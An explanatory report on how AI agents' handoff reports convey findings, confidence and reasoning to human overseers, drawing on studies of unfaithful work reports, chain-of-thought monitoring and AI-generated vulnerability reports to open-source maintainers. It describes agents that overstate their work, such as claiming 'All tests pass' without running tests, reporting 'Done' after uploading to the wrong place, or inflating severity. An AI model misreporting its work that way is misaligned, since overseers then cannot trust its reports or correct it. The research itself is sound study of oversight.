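# How AI Systems Should Report Uncertainty and Reasoning to Human Overseers

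## What a handoff report is and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, edit files and send messages as well as write text. When an agent finishes a job or can get no further, it normally writes a handoff report, which is an account of the work for a person who has to decide what happens next. The report may be two lines at the end of a coding session or several pages on a suspected security hole. The overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept, check, correct or stop the work. The recipient is whoever receives a particular report, including people who never asked for the work, such as a volunteer who maintains a free program and gets a list of faults from a stranger's agent.

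Handing over a task midway was a known hazard long before AI. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) counts handovers among the most frequent sites of critical error in high-stakes work, with cases from hospitals, aviation and chemical processing. The person taking over often has only a written report to show where the task stands. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has assumed a designer chose what the operator's display would show. An AI agent, however, does the work and also writes the report that serves as the display.

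### Work that nobody watched

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it.

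Some firms go much further. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* describes an advertising group whose coding agents run for 36 to 48 hours with no one watching. On larger projects, several agents split the job, test the code and review each other's work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day of human work by mid-August. In a November update under the same title, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Those hours are how long a person would take, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. In OpenAI's September figures, people still intervened at least once in over half of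 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But a researcher who receives about three days' worth of agent work each day can hardly follow it line by line.

There is usually a full record of what an agent did, called the trajectory, which includes its messages, commands, tool results and file changes. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the median session ran to 59 actions and the median closing report made four claims. A report that mentioned everything would be as long as the trajectory, so leaving things out is not in itself a fault. But few people open the trajectory. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work, and the only one a later agent has when it resumes the job.

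### The parts of a report

An invented case will help to keep the terms apart. A finance manager asks an agent to look through the company's payroll program before the end-of-year run. Two hours later she finds this message:

> The overtime routine underpays staff whose Sunday shift runs past midnight. It pays the later hours at Monday's rate. I ran it on 40 stored timesheets and three came out too low. I have attached timesheet 17, which shows the error every time. I did not check holiday pay. I am 90% confident that this is a fault. I looked at this routine because it splits shifts by date, which often causes errors. Please approve the attached fix before Friday.

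The message contains a finding (the underpayment), evidence for it (the 40 timesheets), a note of what the agent left unchecked, a stated confidence, reasoning and a request for a decision. Timesheet 17 is a reproducer, a test case or set of steps that makes a reported fault happen again. The message lacks provenance, the link from a claim to the particular run, file, source or observation it came from. If "three came out too low" linked to the saved test output, the manager could open it and count the low results.

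Published advice on what a handoff report should contain varies with the reason for the handoff. For an agent that is stuck, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including the original goal word for word, what the agent has tried and failed at, why it stopped, the saved state of the work, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, recommends giving the reviewer the relevant evidence, the proposed action and the unresolved uncertainty, along with the authority to pause or reject the work. For finished work, Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success specify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. A report is complete if it contains what a recipient needs to investigate it, but a complete report can still describe a fault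 that does not exist.

### Four properties that come apart

Whether the manager should approve the fix depends on whether the finding is true, the report accurately describes the work, the stated confidence is well calibrated, and the explanation reflects the actual reasoning. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

If the staff contract sets the ordinary rate from midnight onwards, the program pays what it should and the finding is false. Everything else in the message can still be true. The agent did run 40 timesheets, three did come out below the Sunday rate, and the splitting of shifts did lead it to the finding. The error is also consistent with good calibration, because a well-calibrated agent will be wrong about one in ten of the findings it gives at 90%. Researchers seldom have direct access to the truth, so they use validity, which means whether those able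 to judge a finding confirm it as real. If the manager approves the fix without opening the contract, that is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and checking would have shown it.

Now suppose the fault is real, but 28 of the 40 timesheets failed to load, so the agent tested only twelve. The fix is still right, but the report is unfaithful. A report is faithful if the trajectory supports its claims about the work, whether or not the work succeeded, so "I ran out of time and found nothing" can be faithful. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. They count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond them, so an unfaithful claim may later turn out to be true. Their cases rarely involve claims invented from nothing. In one, an agent merged some changes, passed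 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded to a different place from the one the user's request concerned.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true, and it cannot be judged from a single message. Even if the payroll fault is real, the tests were as described and the reasoning is honest, the agent may attach "90%" to everything it finds. If the manager kept a tally of 50 such findings and only 30 proved real, she would learn that findings the agent marks "90%" are real about 60% of the time. Most recipients keep no tally, and someone who receives one report from an unfamiliar system has no earlier findings to count.

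Last, suppose the agent examined the overtime routine because a former employee had left a comment in the code, "midnight shifts wrong??", but its report doesn't mention the comment. The fault is real, the agent ran the tests, and its confidence is sound. Its account of its reasoning is still unfaithful, because a faithful account names the factors that produced the answer. One could check the comment's influence by deleting it and seeing whether the agent then skips the routine. The omission may lead the manager to trust the agent to find similar faults in the rest of the program, where nobody left a hint.

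### Three accounts an agent gives of itself

The payroll message mainly reports actions, which someone with the trajectory can check line by line. Claims about outcomes are harder to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of a report that ended "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had only searched the text of the test files and had never run them. A reader cannot tell from the log whether the tests would have passed.

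The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It is also output, even though it appears to show the process, and comparing it with the list of commands does not establish that it drove the result. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding test for a faithful step. The model's internal activity must carry the content of the step, and that content must help cause the answer.

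They separate this from monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from its reasoning text. If the payroll agent's chain of thought contained the words "28 files will not load, I will give the total as 40", a monitor could catch the misreport even if the text left out much else that shaped the model's behaviour. A monitor can also have the reasoning available and be unable to judge it. In one of their tests, a model claimed that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. A jury of three language models accepted the analysis unanimously, even though it had been given the correct answer. Human reviewers rejected the analysis because the instructions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory.

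An explanation given afterwards is a new text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to whatever caused the earlier choice. If the manager writes back to ask why the agent looked at overtime, the model may simply give a plausible reason for doing so. A confession is a kind of later account in which the model reports on whether it followed its instructions. It is written separately, after the main answer, and rewarded only for honesty.

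Overseers mostly see the report of actions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described skimming change summaries, stated rationales and test results. One was glad to have the agent's thinking on screen but added, "I don't read through every single thing it does." Often there is little thinking to read. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich contained any thinking text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the sessions recorded summaries instead of the original thinking. Li and colleagues warn that such a summary can leave out the hedging and backtracking a reader needs to judge how sure the model was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation afterwards exists only if someone asks for it.

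### What the agent may be unsure of

When an agent reports "I am 90% confident," it doesn't specify what it is unsure about. It may be unsure about the world, such as whether the contract really does set the ordinary rate after midnight. It may be unsure whether it did the work properly, such as whether its test used this year's pay table. Or it may be unsure what the manager wanted, since a request to "look through" a program could mean listing faults or repairing them. Reading the contract would resolve the first doubt and rerunning the test would resolve the second, but only the manager can clarify what she meant.

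A good result does little to remove doubt about the work. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a paper on code review, cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of an agent's passing runs had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing verification. In those runs, the process gave no reason to expect a correct result the next time.

An agent that is unsure what a request means should ask, preferably before doing the work. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent sends a human colleague a short question with fixed options, and a default applies if nobody answers in time. When the agent has low confidence and conflicting evidence, the protocol has it decline to answer and pass the case to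 a person. In Anthropic's data, 13% of the times Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 35% of the times, to offer a choice between approaches. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### How researchers study these reports

No one method reaches all four properties, and the methods fail in different places.

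| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony: surveys, interviews, published rules | What recipients ask for and find missing | Whether getting it would improve their decisions |
| Field records of reports and their fate | What recipients accept or reject in real work | Why they did so, and whether they were right |
| Audits of reports against trajectories | How often claims about the work lack support | What produced the claims |
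| Trials and comparisons of report formats | Whether a template or feedback changes the reports | Whether the gain carries over to other tasks |
| Experiments on models | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether stated reasons match the factors the experimenter changed | How the model behaves in ordinary use |
| Experiments with people | Whether a report or explanation changes what reviewers decide | How experts decide when the stakes are their own |

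The last gap is wide at present: Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the controlled studies of oversight as mostly artificial checking tasks with proxy measures.

Much of the field evidence also comes from software. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of its commercial traffic, and coding tools keep logs that an auditor can read. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a collection outside coding on which to repeat their study, one candidate stored actions and screen coordinates but no text from the agent. Records in a hospital or a payroll office have different gaps. Bishop and colleagues note that system logs capture only what someone has set them up to capture and omit conversation and intent, so an auditor there would have less to check a report against.

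## What recipients say they need: surveys, interviews and published rules

The finance manager in the payroll example asked for the work, knows the program and can write back with questions. Maintainers, the developers who look after free software, have written the most about what they want from AI reports, and they are in a harder position. Many are volunteers, and strangers send them reports of security flaws that agents have found. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that monthly messages to the security inbox at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from around nine to roughly 70.

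Some maintainers say what they want in blog posts and interviews, while others publish intake rules that set out what a report must contain before anyone will look at it. A rule is better evidence of a need than a complaint, because a project that turns reports away risks missing a real flaw.

### Reports of security flaws

A maintainer who gets such a report has to decide whether the fault exists, whether an attacker could exploit it (which makes it a vulnerability and not just a bug), how serious it is and how to fix it. Until early 2026, much of the work was finding out whether the fault existed. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one of the old reports, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the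 debugging session was made up. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that such reports have practically vanished since the spring. In recent months curl has received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all involving some use of AI, and they are typically accurate.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, changed its rules for security reports in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. People who report flaws to its security team must now validate AI-assisted findings first and include a working proof of concept. GitHub wants to see a concrete effect on security, and a proof of concept usually goes beyond a reproducer by showing what an attacker could gain from the flaw. GitHub engineer Jarom Brown also asked reporters to be concise, because padding slows down everyone who has to sort the reports.

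Stenberg values reproducers too, and finds that AI often produces good ones. Making them used to be a complicated part of the reporter's work but now takes "just a prompt or two". That helps maintainers who want to run the reproducer, but it also means that requiring a proof of concept no longer keeps out many people who have put in little effort.

He now complains instead that reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He writes that in a good submission, a person briefly explains the problem in the first paragraph and then gives the full report. He would keep all the evidence but put that short explanation first.

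He also finds the reports weak on security context, meaning how people actually use a program and what an attacker could do to them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes AI models that combine options nobody is likely to use together, or that report a failure that happens so regularly that any developer would notice it immediately. A proof of concept for such a fault may work even though no user is at risk. Over 90% of curl's submissions in the last few years quickly turned out to be below high severity, and he says it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. Since 26 October, curl has required reporters to file everything below high severity in public, in the hope that more people will help assess the reports.

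People who send reports have noticed the same weakness. In Help Net Security's *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (2026), the GitHub researcher Kevin Stubbings says his model kept flagging minor issues after he had told it not to. It also sometimes misjudged the harm, for example where an app's internal storage silently overrode the files an attacker could change. Stenberg points out that human reporters are bad at judging severity too, so a maintainer has reason to discount the severity rating on any report.

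Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wants people who report flaws to do more than pass on a finding. Help Net Security quotes him complaining that different people were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws to the kernel's security list. He wrote that anyone who wants to add value should read the documentation and "create a patch too". AI tools can often write the patch. Stenberg's slides list patches among the things AI now generates, but the reports curl receives rarely include fixes.

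Torvalds also asks senders to understand what they send. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to help with maintainers' follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). If the sender cannot answer, the maintainer has to work out the rest from the agent's text alone.

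Some maintainers would rather not have fixes from outsiders. In a July message on a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2026), one open-source developer wrote that the bugs are now real but mostly of no practical use to an attacker. The developer did not want an outside consultant "telling us what to fix and how" and asked for more contributors instead.

### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the two companies reduced thousands of unchecked AI findings to 99 confirmed reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's Security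 Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the flaws by hand, which took about two days per project, and worked out fixes before anyone contacted the maintainers. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases.

A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before repair could start, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

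These remarks come from friendly participants. All six projects came from those that GitHub's open-source security fund supports, and Microsoft announced a new security model alongside the results. The pilot also gave maintainers fewer reports, removed duplicates, had a person confirm the reports and included proposed fixes. Because it made all these changes at once, the maintainers' approval does not show which they valued most.

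Stenberg describes a different division of time at curl, where assessing a report takes hours to days and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Better reports take longer to assess. The two accounts may be compatible, since the pilot's researchers had done much of the assessing before the maintainers saw anything. One of Stenberg's slides quotes Contrast Security, a security company, on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Given the gap between scanning and reviewing costs, it is unsurprising that most of what maintainers ask for is work they want the sender to do.

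### What senders promise

Anthropic has agreed to do some of that work for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company says that a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. It labels reports that began with an AI system. When its tools produce a candidate patch, it includes the patch, labels its provenance (presumably whether a person or a model wrote it) and offers to help finish it. It also undertakes to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. If the company and a maintainer disagree about severity, it will generally defer to the maintainer.

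Anthropic does not promise to keep reports short, which was Stenberg's complaint, or to include a reproducer. The agreed pace also has to fit a disclosure deadline. For reports from January 2027 onwards, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released, if sooner. The earlier limit was 90 days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.

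The promise of human review is qualified by the word "generally", and Anthropic has made a large exception to it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that the company's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed, model-written reports to projects that opt in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and that it described its human capacity as the bottleneck. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. So at least some maintainers preferred getting every report unchecked to waiting for a checked selection.

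In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), researcher Peter Stöckli says GitHub's Security Lab validates each of its own reports by hand and includes a clear proof of concept. Researchers typically write from their own accounts so that maintainers know whom to ask, and they help write and test the fix. Stöckli believes these practices together contribute to the lab's 95% fix rate, but he offers no comparison with reports that lacked any of them.

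The usefulness of labeling reports that involve AI depends on how many would carry the label. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked security issues for GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, decided in July to treat all reports alike. In Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), he explains that reporters rarely disclose AI use and that reports made without AI have become unusual. At curl, where every recent report involved AI, Stenberg would learn nothing from the label.

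Labeling a report as AI-generated does matter where a project has separate rules for such reports. The Linux kernel project publishes apparently AI-generated reports immediately, on the reasoning that attackers can probably find the same flaws, and some GNOME projects ban AI-generated text in reports. But a ban gives senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI. A maintainer deciding what to read first would benefit more from knowing whether a person has confirmed the flaw. For example, Anthropic's opt-in reports and its reviewed reports both come from AI but need very different amounts of checking.

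### Whether to include the prompt

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, has published a proposal that would make reports disclose much more. In Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, the argument is that the report is only the agent's summary, and that a summary can hide failed attempts and present guesses as facts. The prompt, meaning the instructions someone gave the model, would show whether the agent was looking for exploitable flaws or for anything that sounded alarming. A report should therefore include:

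- the prompt and the name and version of the model;
- how much of the code and other context the model received, and the exact version of the software it examined;
- the tools it could use, and how many runs and retries it took;
- whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning.

The generated report would be included as supporting material. The proposal gives reasons but includes no trial, so the best available test is to ask which items would help a maintainer make the necessary decisions.

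Stating the software version would clearly help, because a reproducer may fail on a different version, and then the maintainer cannot tell a false report from an outdated one. Experience at GitHub's Advisory Database, which publishes checked notices of known flaws, gives some support for this. In Help Net Security's *Vulnerability reports are arriving faster than GitHub can review them* (2026), Madison Ficorilli, who leads the database's curators, says they can publish a notice within a few minutes if it clearly names the affected package, gives the range of versions and tags the fix. Notices take longer when the curators have to rebuild the version range from the code's history or when sources disagree about what is affected. A report can also state in one line how the flaw was verified, which helps the maintainer decide how much checking remains.

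The case for disclosing the prompt is weaker. If a reproducer works, the fault exists, whatever the agent was looking for. The prompt doesn't show whether anyone uses the program in a way that would trigger the fault, and Stenberg finds the reports weakest on this point. Rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the finding, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. There may also be no single prompt to disclose. Stöckli's team splits an audit into many small tasks and adjusts the instructions for each model, so a full disclosure could be longer than the report.

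The prompt and the number of runs are more useful when there is nothing to reproduce. If an agent reports that it examined the payroll program and found no other faults, the manager needs to know what it looked for, where, and how thoroughly to judge that claim. The same applies to a theoretical weakness that nobody has managed to trigger. For an ordinary flaw report, putting these details in an attachment would satisfy the Eclipse Foundation without giving Stenberg more to read.

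### Reviewing code and supervising agents

Maintainers also receive finished changes to their code. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reports that 64% of maintainers on projects with more than 50 contributors say AI-assisted contributions have lengthened their reviews. Reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first glance but lack proper tests, coherence or a sense of how the whole program fits together, so the code may do what its author intended and still be wrong for the project. Stenberg describes vulnerability reports in similar terms.

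Only 35% of projects have a policy that permits AI-assisted contributions, and another 10% ban them. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under most written policies, contributors are responsible for checking their own work and are expected to disclose AI use. About one in five contributors never mention AI. Six in ten say they review AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, which is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' estimate that a quarter of incoming changes are low-quality AI output. Both figures are self-reported, and careful contributors may have been more likely to answer a survey, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

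A fluent submission can also remove clues that reviewers used to rely on. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, collected maintainers' remarks from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for open-source mentors. One mentor used to be able to tell from a newcomer's patch what had confused them and which design decisions they had found hard, and said that language models now hide these gaps. Notes on what a contributor was unsure of would restore some of that information. However, the most common theme was the volume of submissions, with 77 passages against 35 on poor quality, and writing individual reports better would not solve that problem. The researchers searched the blogs and Reddit with phrases such as "low-quality contributions", so their material will lean towards people with a grievance.

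Developers who run their own agents have different needs, because they set the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 such developers, most said that agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervision mentally demanding. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes what that supervision involves. After agreeing on a plan with the developer, the agent may interpret it differently, change its criteria, make unintended assumptions or widen the task. The developer has to notice this during the work or afterwards, and keep understanding code that they did not write. Some look for faults that a passing test would not reveal, such as duplicated code or code that never runs.

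For these developers, the most useful part of a handoff report may be a list of departures from the plan, because they already know the goal. A maintainer reviewing a stranger's work has never seen it. The final report is also only one of the developers' sources. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that oversight consists of improvised practices that start as early as configuration and planning and continue through verification.

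Security teams that use agents to work through old alerts need assurance about the repair. Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub executive, says in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026) that a fix should come with an explanation of the risk it addresses and evidence that it closes the hole without changing the program's normal behaviour. GitHub sells such a tool, so this is a vendor's view of what customers should want. It is still a sensible addition to Torvalds's request, because a patch without such evidence gives the maintainer one more thing to check.

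### Agreement and conflict

| What they ask for | Maintainers sent flaw reports | Maintainers reviewing code | Developers running agents | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | A brief opening by a person, and no padding | No clear request | They skim summaries | Conflicts with full disclosure unless the detail goes in an attachment |
| Evidence they can run | A reproducer or proof of concept | Proper tests | Test results | Agreement |
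| Context | Who is at risk in real use | Fit with the rest of the program | Departures from the plan | Agreement on the need, but each group needs different facts |
| A fix | Many want a patch, some prefer new contributors | The submission is the change | The agent has often made the change | Conflict among maintainers |
| Someone who understands the work | A sender who can answer questions | A contributor who has reviewed the code | The developer has to understand it | Agreement, though the duty falls on different people |
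| A label for AI origin | GNOME treats all reports alike, the Linux kernel does not | Most written policies require it | They know already | Conflict |
| Prompt, model and tools | The Eclipse Foundation proposes it | No clear request | They wrote the prompt | Conflicts with short text |

None of the maintainers asks for a stated confidence, and the payroll message suggests why. If timesheet 17 shows the low payment every time, a figure of 90% adds nothing on whether the program pays too little. The manager would still be unsure whether the contract makes that payment wrong. A confidence figure could help with that question if it was well calibrated and came with a statement of what it referred to. But answering the question requires judging context, which Stubbings and Stenberg both found models do poorly. A maintainer who has seen many exaggerated severity ratings also has little reason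 to want a percentage as well.

People can also ask for things that would not improve their decisions. A patch saves a maintainer work whether or not it helps them judge the finding, and it could make their judgement worse. The manager with a Friday deadline has less reason to open the staff contract if a fix is already attached. The maintainers in the MDASH pilot said the reports saved effort, but nobody measured whether they rejected more of the mistaken reports. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know which findings are wrong.

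Overloaded volunteers are also unusual overseers because they did not ask for the reports, often do not know the sender and may never hear from them again. They therefore want each report to be self-contained and quick to dismiss. A manager who uses the same agent every week, by contrast, can ask it for more detail and build up a record of its mistakes. She might accept a longer report if it gave a fuller account of what the agent left unchecked. Priorities also vary among maintainers by project size. The Linux Foundation's respondents on small projects worried most about code quality, while those on large projects worried most about burnout.

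All of these groups work in software, where a recipient can often settle a dispute by running the code. A doctor can't reproduce an illness to check an AI system's reading of a scan, and an analyst can't rerun a past event, so recipients in such fields often have to rely more on the sources behind a claim and on how sure the system is.

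## What recipients accept and reject: records of AI-reported findings

Maintainers say they want something they can run, a short account of the problem and a sender who understands it. Open-source projects keep public records of the reports they receive and how maintainers reply, which partly show whether reports that meet these criteria are accepted more often.

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They drew 100 projects at random from 376 popular ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. About two thirds of the reports describe faults that somebody ran into while using the program, so most are everyday bug reports rather than the private security reports that Stenberg and other maintainers complain about.

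### Coding the reports

The team had a language model read each report and the discussion below it to determine whether AI had been involved. A report counted as AI-discovered if an AI system first spotted the fault, and as AI-assisted if a person found the fault and then used AI, for example to diagnose it. If maintainers suspected AI involvement but nobody confirmed it, the model labeled the report "suspected". It labeled all remaining reports "other", including those where nobody could tell whether AI was involved. A second language model repeated the classification, and three human reviewers settled the cases where the models disagreed. This process would have missed any mistake that both models made.

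This produced 3,000 AI-involved reports, or 2.5% of the total: 2,508 AI-assisted, 396 AI-discovered and 96 suspected. Their share of all reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. AI-discovered reports rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the method depends on people mentioning AI. In Catanzaro's experience at GNOME, reporters rarely do. So the "other" group must contain some AI-assisted reports, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction if people who disclose their AI use are more careful than those who hide it.

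The team judged completeness by looking for seven elements in the opening report: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the fault, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the software environment. They rated a report highly complete if all seven were concrete enough for a maintainer to investigate without major assumptions. They used the maintainers' replies to code each report as valid, invalid or uncertain.

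Projects differ greatly in what reports they attract and how strictly they judge them. Python projects, for instance, received 47.5% of the AI-involved reports but only 23.8% of all reports. Liu and colleagues therefore compared AI-involved reports only with other reports that the same project received in the same quarter. They calculated the difference within each group, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups with more AI-involved reports.

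### Fuller reports, but no more often valid

Of the AI-involved reports, 50.70% were highly complete, compared with 33.77% of the others. The gap was 8.72 percentage points within the same project and quarter, so about half of the raw difference came from where and when people used AI. AI-involved reports were also missing fewer elements, though a quarter still lacked adequate steps to reproduce the fault. They were longer too, with a median of 2,573 characters compared with 1,636, which fits Stenberg's complaint about length.

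The adjustment mattered even more for validity. Among reports with a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed 61.00% of the AI-involved ones and 51.28% of the others. Within the same project and quarter, the adjusted confirmation rate was 0.37 percentage points lower for AI-involved reports, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The fuller reports associated with AI were no more often valid, even though completeness and validity go together across the whole collection. Maintainers confirmed 60.33% of the highly complete reports they ruled on, 48.87% of the moderately complete ones and 38.14% of those with poor completeness. At these rates, the improvement in completeness associated with AI would raise validity by only about one and a half percentage points, even if completeness were the cause, and a gain that small would be hard to detect. This can explain the result without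 assuming that AI makes bad findings look good, although it may do that too.

Nearly half of the AI-involved reports (48.80%) never got a clear verdict, and neither did 62.37% of the AI-discovered ones. Maintainers confirmed a quarter of all AI-discovered reports, 10.92 percentage points fewer than for comparable reports. Among the AI-discovered reports they ruled on, they confirmed two thirds, which was not significantly different from the rate for other reports. Within 30 days, maintainers took an average of 0.93 fewer actions on each AI-discovered report than on comparable reports, such as asking for information, trying to reproduce the fault or suggesting a fix. Of 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comment.

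Reports of faults discovered by AI usually get no response. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to pursue a fault that has hurt no user and has no active reporter to answer questions. This is a guess, but it agrees with what maintainers say about missing context. Without responses, the sender also lacks the tally of outcomes that would show whether the agent's confidence is justified.

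Maintainers took an average of 0.46 more actions on each AI-assisted report than on comparable reports, including more requests for information, even though the AI-assisted reports were more complete. A report can fill in every section without making clear what the reporter saw and what the model inferred. Liu and colleagues recommend that reporters describe the observed failure first and put AI-generated explanations and fixes in a separate section.

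Two of their examples show that a confident label can be a poor guide to whether a finding is correct. In January 2026 Browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, received a report from an automated scanner running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report listed ten findings, described a "multi-agent review" as having already removed false positives, and marked an attack scenario as "Validated". The attack required control over a web address, but a project member replied that the address was a constant written into the code. In March a reporter told OpenSSL that a check for missing encryption keys was backwards. The reporter admitted to being no expert on the type of chip concerned, said that Claude had found the error, and explained in a few lines how the code contradicted its own comment. The claim took a minute to check, and the maintainer recognised a copying error and promised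 a fix. Liu and colleagues chose these cases for contrast, so the cases don't show how often hedged reports turn out better.

### Which uses of AI go with valid reports

Liu and colleagues also asked whether it matters what people use AI for. They fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 reports with a clear verdict and expressed the results as odds ratios. The model controlled for the project, the quarter, how the fault came to light, how complete the report was, and whether AI discovered the fault or assisted.

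Reports in which AI helped to reproduce or test the fault had an odds ratio of 2.25. This means their odds of confirmation were 2.25 times those of reports without such help, not that they were 2.25 times as likely to be confirmed. The odds are the chance that a report is confirmed divided by the chance that it is not. If maintainers confirm 60 out of 100 reports without such help, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives about 3.4, which corresponds to 77 confirmed reports out of 100.

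| What AI helped with | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Confirmed out of 100, if 60 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 77 |
| Diagnosis | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 68 |
| Suggesting a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 67 |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 61 |

Only the results for reproduction and diagnosis remained statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many factors at once. The interval for reproduction is wide, from 64 to 87 confirmed reports in the example. The intervals for diagnosis and writing overlap substantially, so the figures do not establish that help with diagnosis is better than help with writing. The figures also show no sign that better prose makes a finding more likely to be confirmed.

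These are associations, and they could arise without AI improving anything. People who have AI build a test may be more careful reporters in general. Someone who tries to reproduce a fault and fails may never file the report, so the test would filter out a false finding without making any other finding more accurate. "Valid" here also means that a maintainer confirmed the fault, which is easier with a working test, so some real faults reported without one will have been marked invalid or uncertain. Filtering and easier confirmation would still be good reasons to ask for a reproducer. Separating these explanations would require assigning reporters to different uses of AI, which the team did not do when it later filed 53 reports under its own guidelines.

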